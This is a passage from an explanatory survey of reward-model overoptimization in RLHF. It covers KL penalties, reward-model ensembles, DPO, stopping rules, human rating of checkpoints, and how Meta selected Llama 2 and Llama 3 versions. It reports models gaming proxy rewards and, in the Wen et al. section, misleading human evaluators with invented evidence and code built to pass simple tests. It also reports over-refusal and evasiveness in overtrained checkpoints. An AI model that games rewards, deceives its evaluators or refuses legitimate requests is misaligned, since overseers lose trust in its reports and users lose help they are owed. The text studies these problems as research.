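where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Quality rises in proportion to $d$ until the budget reaches the limit that the data set, and then levels off. Doubling the number of comparisons raises $\log M$ by only 0.69, so data extend the useful budget slowly. The formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, which used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers. A plateau seems to contradict a fall. But the formula comes from a bound on what any method can achieve with a given budget, and a run that keeps chasing the proxy can do worse than the bound allows. It also holds only up to a constant factor, so it does not give a stopping point in nats.

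### Why KL cannot compare the two methods

In the invented example, reinforcement learning peaks at about four times the KL divergence of best-of-n, but that does not mean it optimizes four times as hard. Best-of-n only returns answers that the starting policy wrote, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives about 10 nats, and reaching 28 nats would take about four trillion answers. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, and some of the divergence may come from changes that affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

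Even within one method, a KL reading can mislead. In the ordinary RLHF runs in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL overshot and then fell as training settled, so a rule that ends the run at a target KL could stop training too early. Projects also estimate KL differently, so a threshold in nats from one may not mean the same thing in another. The simplest estimator is noisy and can be negative, which true KL divergence never is, so Coste and colleagues averaged half the squared log-ratio instead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold quality against recorded KL values, including negative ones, and warns against treating the plots as a fitted law.

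### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. In a separate set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient β. Runs with different penalties had about the same gold reward at any given divergence from the starting policy. A larger β made the run settle closer to the starting policy, which had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run earlier.

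At the same KL divergence, penalized runs earned a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs but no more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. The policies must therefore have differed in ways that did not affect the gold reward. The gap may have widened because a penalized run takes more steps to reach the same divergence, which gives the policy more time to learn to exploit the proxy's errors. If so, the gap should shrink as the proxy improves, because with a perfect proxy the two rewards would be identical. A team that compares runs by proxy reward at equal KL would prefer the penalized run even though its gold reward is no higher. Policies that tie on gold reward but differ this much in proxy reward may also differ in tone or caution.

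The researchers warn that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This makes the policy diverge more slowly from its starting point, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

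Other experiments give this result mixed support. Coste and colleagues found that a β of 0.2 eliminated the decline against a single reward model but lowered final performance considerably, much as stopping well short of the peak would. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference policy worked better than a lower β. It also tests another alternative to the penalty, discouraging large gradients during training, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes barely affect the reward. The paper argues that proxies tend to be more accurate there, though its proof relies on assumptions that language models do not strictly meet. This method won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than a KL penalty did. It also prevented a collapse in true reward on school math problems graded by a language model.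 The equivalence between a penalty and early stopping may well hold only for a fixed training method.

### Using several reward models

If overoptimization exploits one reward model's errors, training against several might help. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A plain average can still be too high if one model greatly overrates an answer, and the other two methods guard against that. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. In some experiments the team flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

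For best-of-n, the ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated the decline in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, these methods only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. When the team extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, gold reward stayed close to its best level, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

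That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The five reward models shared a pretrained base and a dataset, so they could also share errors, and when all five make the same error, there is no disagreement to penalize. The experiments also used small models and a single gold judge. Some sample answers show the kind of error that judge could miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against one reward model repeatedly says that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty avoids most of the repetition but places the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about a dozen miles south.

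The experiments also suggest that doing well on held-out comparisons is not enough reason to trust a reward model. Of the five reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the worst held-out loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal losses hold up equally well under optimization. Held-out loss may distinguish a good dataset from a poor one, but it did not identify which of these five near-identical models a policy would exploit.

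### DPO peaks too

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. IPO was the method least prone to this, and the 1-billion-parameter models were more prone to it than the larger ones.

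True quality often began to decline before the model had seen all of its training data once. Under a loose constraint, most runs peaked in the first quarter of that pass and then got worse. A team that saved only the final checkpoint of such a run would have missed its best model.

The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula describes this pattern.

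According to Rafailov and colleagues, the problem arises because preference pairs don't fully determine how likely each answer should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. One rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares answer C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has 1% and C has 98%. Training can therefore move probability to answers that no rater has seen without increasing the loss. The researchers observed this with all three methods in a small artificial task.

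Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Across checkpoints, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking preference pairs was closely related to its win rate. Among models of the same size trained with IPO, for example, accuracy did not predict which wrote better summaries. Answer length explains part of the decline, since weaker models relied on it more, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization.

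### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

Collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers can help correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected benefit but did not test it. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under those assumptions, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold reward by $b\,d \log k$. The second round would add $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$, so each round should help less than the last.

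In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimization remained with every method they tried. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, roughly as the formula predicts.

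The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and from restarting the policy from the SFT model each round. Anthropic restarted this way when it retrained its assistant weekly in 2022. Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier because overoptimized policies were hard to repair. In the worst setup, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but only over short distances, whereas these runs took 6,000 steps per round. When a team builds each round on the last, stopping too late in one round can damage all the later ones.

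### Automatic rules for stopping and choosing

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware. It stops a job when the evaluation score has dropped twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In the paper's main test, the rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut off about 65% of the healthy runs, and stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing ones.

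Zhang and colleagues simulated these runs, using quality curves they generated themselves, based partly on results from Gao and colleagues. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising. Real runs also level off. When quality is flat, noise alone will put three consecutive scores in falling order one time in six, though stopping a flat run does little harm. With the noisiest scores tested, 81% of the runs the rule stopped were overoptimizing, and it caught 70% of all overoptimizing runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main step still missing is to test the rule on records of real training runs.

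The rule also requires someone to decide in advance how often to evaluate and how many drops to tolerate. In the simulator, it stopped 127 jobs after one drop, 93 after two, 57 after three and 2 after four, because most runs ended before a fourth drop could occur. Above all, the rule depends on an evaluation score that tracks true quality. If the score comes from a benchmark that rewards long answers, the rule will let a model keep getting wordier.

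Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, choose a checkpoint using rewards from training, without a separate evaluation. For each checkpoint, their method ranks the questions from the previous 100 training steps by how uncertain the model was, judged by the average probability it gave to the words of its own answers. It then averages the reward on the most uncertain few percent and picks the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that only hard questions still distinguish between checkpoints.

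The team trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on three sets of math problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. The method found the best checkpoint, or tied for it, in 20 of 36 comparisons, while taking the last checkpoint did so in 7. Many of the differences were small. One benchmark has only 50 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is about one more correct answer. The researchers used one of the four benchmarks to tune the percentage of questions, which gave the method a slight advantage there.

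This approach needs a reward that is reliable on the questions the model finds hardest, such as a program that checks math answers can provide. A reward model that scores conversation may be least reliable on unusual questions, and overoptimization inflates its score. In chat training, Nguyen and colleagues' method could therefore favor the checkpoint that exploits the reward model most. Both rules thus require a person to supply the standard of quality, either as an evaluation or as a reward.

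### When the judge is also a model

The gold reward is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers gave "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Choosing among 100 gave an answer about tornadoes with a higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34, the pattern expected from overoptimization. Choosing among 30,000, however, gave an answer about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55, which makes it better than "A sponge" by the experiment's definition of quality. Averaging over many prompts smooths out such oddities, but it cannot correct a consistent bias in the gold model.

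The researchers acknowledge that their experiments measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. If raters choose answers that merely look right, a proxy that predicts their choices perfectly will still mislead. The gold and proxy models may also share blind spots because both derive from GPT-3, so real overoptimization could begin earlier than the curves suggest. The researchers add that more capable models might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately, in which case the trends they measured might no longer hold.

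These experiments also measure quality as a single number. In the invented reinforcement learning example, a checkpoint at 14 nats, before the peak, has the same gold reward as one at 49 nats, after it. The later checkpoint has moved much further from the SFT model and may be wordier, warmer or quicker to refuse. Because their gold rewards are equal, a developer choosing between them has to decide which behavior is acceptable.

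A team training a real assistant does not have a gold curve. If it had a model that measured true quality, it would train on that model's score, and the score would become a proxy. The team can instead hold back some preference data to train a second reward model, or pay people to rate a few checkpoints.

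## Experiments in which people rated successive checkpoints

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and paid people to judge the summaries. As training optimized the models more strongly against the reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Two years later, Gao and colleagues found curves of the same shape using a simulated judge.

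### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

The team trained a range of policies against an early version of its reward model, varying β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written for their own posts. Because every policy was compared with the same set of summaries, the researchers could place them all on one scale. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries more often after light optimization. With further optimization, they preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher reward model scores were less popular with labelers.

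In three runs against that reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Among the policies whose summaries the team printed, the most heavily optimized had reached about 250 nats. Spread over 48 tokens, that is roughly 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as probable as under the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues describe this policy's summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

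These policies came from separate runs, so they are not strictly successive checkpoints. Treating them as stages of one run relies on the later finding that a KL penalty affects quality much as early stopping does, and separate runs can also differ by chance. Still, human raters judged the decline, using short texts that they could check against the original post.

The same experiments show that a measure used to decide when to stop can become less useful as training continues. ROUGE, a standard automatic metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from an SFT model, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, when both came from a model trained on feedback. A team relying on ROUGE would have had a weak signal early in training and none later, when it had to decide whether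 to stop.

People may also find later checkpoints harder to judge. Labelers agreed with each other about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger SFT model, but only 60% on pairs from the feedback-trained model of the same size. The second figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so part of the gap could be due to chance. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

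Stiennon and colleagues also worried that labelers' criteria might shift gradually during the project, making some policies look better or worse than they were. In most batches they therefore included comparisons between the SFT model and the human-written summaries. The labelers' preference on those comparisons stayed roughly constant, which makes it less likely that drift explains the fall.

### A second reward model, then people

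Rating many checkpoints by hand is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also tested a substitute in their 2022 assistant study. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored them throughout with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem than smaller ones.

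This test needs no new labels, and a team could use the divergence as a signal to stop. But it cannot detect errors that both reward models share, which is why Bai and colleagues call it inconclusive. For example, their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. That preference would appear in both halves of the data, so the second reward model would probably score such answers highly too.

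They therefore had crowdworkers compare checkpoints directly. A worker chatted with two models at once, saw one reply from each at every turn, and chose the better one. The team converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means raters prefer the higher-scoring model 64% of the time. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the researchers could plot the reward model's predictions and the crowdworkers' preferences on the same graph.

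Crowdworkers' ratings showed the checkpoints improving a good deal during training, but considerably less than the reward model had predicted. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the conversations from the rating sessions, much of the gap disappeared. During training, the model had written one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the rating sessions the checkpoints wrote every assistant turn. So a large part of the apparent overoptimization came from testing on different conversations. The rest may reflect real errors in the reward model, or the fact that preferences don't always add up. For example, if A beats B by two points and B beats C by two, A may beat C by less than four.

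In the last phase of data collection, the team gave crowdworkers several checkpoints at once, taken from different points in training and different weekly rounds. This let the team compare the checkpoints and kept the data varied, since reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. The team then used the workers' choices to train the next reward model, so a checkpoint could influence later models even if nobody would have picked it for release.

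The raters in that study were a narrow group. Roughly 20 workers on one crowdsourcing platform had produced about 80% of the data when the team vetted them. The team judged how well they wrote, not whether they agreed with anyone else. Agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers averaged about 63%. The Elo ratings are good evidence of these workers' preferences, but weaker evidence of what a wider public would accept.

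### One goal overshoots before the other

A single rating can hide that different behaviors peak at different times. At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while still underoptimizing helpfulness.

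They based this on the reward model's scores on the two kinds of prompt. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's scores were at the far upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its scores on requests for help were still well within that range. Stopping earlier would have limited the canned advice but left the assistant less helpful, while continuing would have made it more helpful but increased the canned advice.

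The problem came partly from the question the team asked its workers. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more harmful* of two replies, to expose as many weaknesses as possible. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but included few examples of a good reply to a bad request. A reply like "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and hard to improve on. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This change to the data mix determined how cautious the assistant would be.

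### Overtraining on AI feedback

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* reported a similar problem in models trained to be harmless using an AI's labels. When Bai and colleagues trained these models too long, some became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to these questions. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained model rejected the idea and then assured the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were.

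People identified this as a fault, apparently by reading samples. The AI feedback can hardly have penalized it much, because training moves a model toward whatever its reward model scores highly, and this one was trained to judge harm using only AI labels. Neither harshness nor reassurance violates a principle that only requires choosing the less harmful answer, so a person had to decide that an assistant should not talk this way.

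The team rewrote some of its 16 principles. It also drew one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. The team trained the reward model on the feedback model's probabilities instead of rounding each one to yes or no.

The team clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60% for the feedback model that reasoned aloud. This helps because it reduces the score gaps that the reward model learns. For a label of probability $p$, the reward model's loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 points for a label of 99% but only 0.4 for a label of 60%. With smaller gaps, the policy gains less from extreme answers, much as it would with a larger β. Smaller gaps also give harmlessness less weight relative to helpfulness, whose human labels the team did not clamp.

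Bai and colleagues report the improvements mostly as qualitative impressions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed or how many training steps it took for the tone to go wrong. Still, the person reading samples applied a standard that was missing from the written principles, and outsiders could see that standard once the team added it.

### One sentence in the raters' instructions

In *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers also compared 24 checkpoints from whole training runs, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Each checkpoint appeared in about 860 helpfulness comparisons on average, enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within 3 or 4 percentage points. The models trained on AI feedback became much more harmless without losing much helpfulness.

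Surprisingly, a model trained with human feedback to be both helpful and harmless lost harmlessness Elo in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that a change in the raters' instructions was responsible. In the earlier assistant study, workers chose the more harmless reply. This time the team told them that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained any objection over the one that avoided it. The human-feedback model was trained on comparisons made under the old instructions and became more evasive as training went on.

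A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an early checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 5% of provocative prompts and a late one to 1%. Flat refusals make up 20% of the early checkpoint's harmless answers and 60% of the late one's. If raters care only about harm and split ties evenly, the late checkpoint wins 52% of comparisons. If they instead break ties in favor of openness, it wins 33%, and the early checkpoint is preferred.

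A second measurement in the same paper supports this reading. The team trained a language model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, using ratings from workers who had tried to provoke harmful responses. They then used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this score, the helpful-and-harmless model became steadily less harmful during training. A developer choosing a checkpoint for harmlessness would have picked a later one by this score than by Elo.

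The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The team had also switched to a different company's workers, and it does not report whether the same checkpoints were rated under both sets of instructions. The predicted harm scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers use such scales differently. The instructions also do not explain every decline. A model trained only for helpfulness lost harmlessness Elo too, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests, and it did become more harmful on the 0-to-4 scale.

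The instructions given to labelers also mattered at OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers six qualities to consider, roughly in order of importance, with faithfulness to the essence of the post first and conciseness fifth. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its SFT counterpart. The curve might have peaked at a different point if conciseness had been listed first.

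The researchers openly defined the task as producing good summaries "according to our judgments", trained labelers to agree with them, and dismissed the lowest performers. This seems reasonable for summaries, but they warn against it for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they say labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect. Both teams published what they told their raters. Otherwise, an outsider who saw a model becoming less harmless on the Elo curves wouldn't know that the definition of harmless had changed.

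### When the model learns to convince its raters

All these experiments rely on people judging late checkpoints about as well as early ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt that they do. They asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers so that they could check the judgments.

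In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to read and test each one. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

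For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in approval |
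|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. They were not trying less hard either, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

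The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of its wrong programs passed only 27% of the full test suite, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt at the same problem, but people caught the errors only in the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

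Human ratings can favor a later checkpoint that is more persuasive but no more accurate. If persuasiveness keeps growing after accuracy levels off, ratings will keep rising, and a team that trains until ratings stop improving will stop too late. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled in the same way.

The study compared one model before and after training, so it does not show when during training the evaluators' judgments became less reliable. It also used fairly small models, tight time limits and tasks that require checking facts or code. The bias it found favors the more optimized model, so a rise in ratings is harder to trust than a fall. Persuasion therefore can't easily explain the decline in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, but it could explain some of the Elo improvement in the assistant study. Readers need no special knowledge, however,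 to notice problems of tone such as harshness and stock reassurance. Expert testers at OpenAI likewise had misgivings about the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Giving raters more help

A team could test the raters as well as the checkpoints by mixing questions with known answers into every rating session and tracking how often people accept wrong answers. If that rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, rising approval is weaker evidence that the model is improving. This works only for questions with a known right answer, which excludes most questions about tone or judgment.

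Another option is to give raters an AI model's criticism of the answer they are judging. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, but describes those tasks as simple compared with problems requiring deep expertise. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here.

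People can also judge the criticism instead of the answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46% of a set of mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers reached 53% accuracy, and people who critiqued those critiques reached 56%. In another mathematics test, their confidence also rose, from 2.2 to 3.6. The accuracy gains are encouraging, but many errors remain. Higher confidence is not reassuring in itself, because the evaluators in the RLHF study were often confident when they were wrong.

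Another option is to combine separate human and AI verdicts, relying on whichever is more likely to be right about each item. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes this along with AI assistance for raters. Its AI rater was more accurate overall than a typical human rater, so people improve the combined verdicts only if they catch errors the AI misses.

In the largest test so far, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks from eight datasets. People and AI made different mistakes often enough that a good combination of their verdicts could beat either alone, but the methods for merging them improved little, on average, on the better of the two. AI assistance sometimes raised people's overall accuracy, though it also made them less likely to correct the AI when it was wrong.

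That side effect could matter a lot when choosing a checkpoint. Developers may well build the assistant from the same base model as the candidates, and the two could then share blind spots. Raters would catch fewer of the errors that the assistant also misses and more of the rest, which would favor the candidate that made the most errors of the first kind.

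## How Llama 2, Llama 3 and other documented models were selected

A team training an assistant may have dozens of candidate models but can usually pay people to rate only a few. Few developers explain how they choose which ones to rate, but Meta did so in some detail for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and how the team chose among variants.

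### How Meta trained and compared the versions

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two model variants, and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected new comparisons every week, eventually more than 1.4 million. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, the team trained a separate reward model for each. It excluded safety comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would generally find the safer answer better.

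Until V4, the team relied on rejection sampling. The latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and the team fine-tuned on the winning answers. This adds fine-tuning to best-of-n, so the model learns to give the winning answers directly. Only the largest model generated answers, but the smaller ones learned from its winning answers, so the reward model's choices shaped those models too. Each new version started again from the base model, much like the restarts that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds.

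Each round also produced several variants. To save money and time, the team first compared them by how much they improved scores from the latest reward models, and later had people validate only the major versions. The team therefore used reward models both to choose the answers a variant learned from and to help evaluate that variant. If the reward models scored long disclaimers too highly, for example, a variant could learn to write them and then score higher in the comparison because of them.

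The reward models were also least reliable when two answers were close in quality. When annotators rated one answer "significantly better", the helpfulness model scored the same answer higher 81% of the time and the safety model 94%. When annotators rated the difference negligible or were unsure, both models matched their choice only about 55% of the time. Variants from the same round probably gave similar answers, so many comparisons between them would have been close. The validation set had 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety, enough to cancel out much of the random error but not a consistent bias.

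### How Meta checked its reward models

Touvron and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and describe several precautions. Three annotators rated a set of answers from 1 to 7, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings well. The team also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, perhaps because the team kept updating its models with fresh comparisons. This second check resembles Anthropic's test with two reward models trained on separate halves of its data. It has a similar weakness, because Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from public datasets and could have shared some errors with the general one.

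Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety by V3. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the margin was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. In a separate evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons a tie, which gives a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap, but we would also expect smaller margins from outside judges if the reward models overrated variants trained on the outputs they selected.

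The last check was part of the next round of data collection, so it added no extra cost. Annotators compared answers from the old and new versions on fresh prompts, so the team could see whether the new one was worse. Every round therefore included human judgment, even those without a formal evaluation. However, a decline in a skill that few prompts require would barely change the overall result.

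Human raters often disagreed too. The team measured agreement among the three raters in its formal evaluations with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. They were lower when the models were evenly matched, as with Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and higher when one model clearly won. Raters comparing two similar candidates are therefore likely to disagree often. The raters also judged only the final answer in a conversation, and the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

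### Problems people found by using the models

Llama 2's RLHF V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. The team noticed this through what it calls qualitative analysis. V3 had learned only from V2's answers, so the team began training later versions on the best answers from all earlier versions as well. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures. An average score can easily hide a loss like this because few prompts ask for a poem, so someone had to read the model's poems and decide that the rhymes were worth fixing.

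A separate experiment shows that a model can become too cautious without its average scores getting worse. The team trained six variants on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data grew, the average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. By those measures, the variant with all the safety data was the best choice. But staff who talked to the models found that those with more safety training answered certain questions too conservatively.

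The team then built a classifier to count false refusals, which staff had already noticed. These are refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. The rate rose as the team added safety data, but even with all of it, only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts were falsely refused. The rate also rose, and was much higher, on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Even with these measurements, choosing among the six variants would still require a judgment about how many false refusals to accept in exchange for fewer unsafe answers.

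Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which won more than 75% of comparisons with similar open models in human evaluations. Meta still delayed its release because there had not been enough time for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. More than 350 people took part in red teaming for Llama 2.

### Llama 2's penalty and stopping rule

After V4, the team added PPO, starting from the rejection sampling checkpoint. They ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping. Each iteration used 512 answers and took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a run of that model took 18 to 37 hours and covered roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers.

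β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The team also whitened the reward scores, which normally means rescaling them to a standard deviation of one. On that scale, 100 nats of KL divergence cost a small model one standard deviation of reward, and a large model could move 200 nats for the same price. As in GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the ideal policy at such a small β would hardly vary its answers, and a few hundred iterations could not take a model anywhere near it. The stopping point therefore probably did more than β to limit how far the models moved, although Touvron and colleagues say that the penalty helped keep training stable and reduced reward hacking.

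Another setting determined when safety took priority over helpfulness. PPO used the safety score if staff had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also flagged more acceptable ones.

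### Llama 3: the best checkpoint, or several

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT and DPO. The team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. It set β to 0.1 and added a second loss term that kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

In each round, a model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the team used the reward model to select one for SFT. The generating model was usually the "best performing checkpoint" of the previous round or the best one for a particular capability. For coding prompts, the answers came from a separate expert, which the team trained by continuing pretraining on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, and then applying similar post-training. A checkpoint could therefore influence the assistant without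 being a candidate for release, as also happened at Anthropic in 2022.

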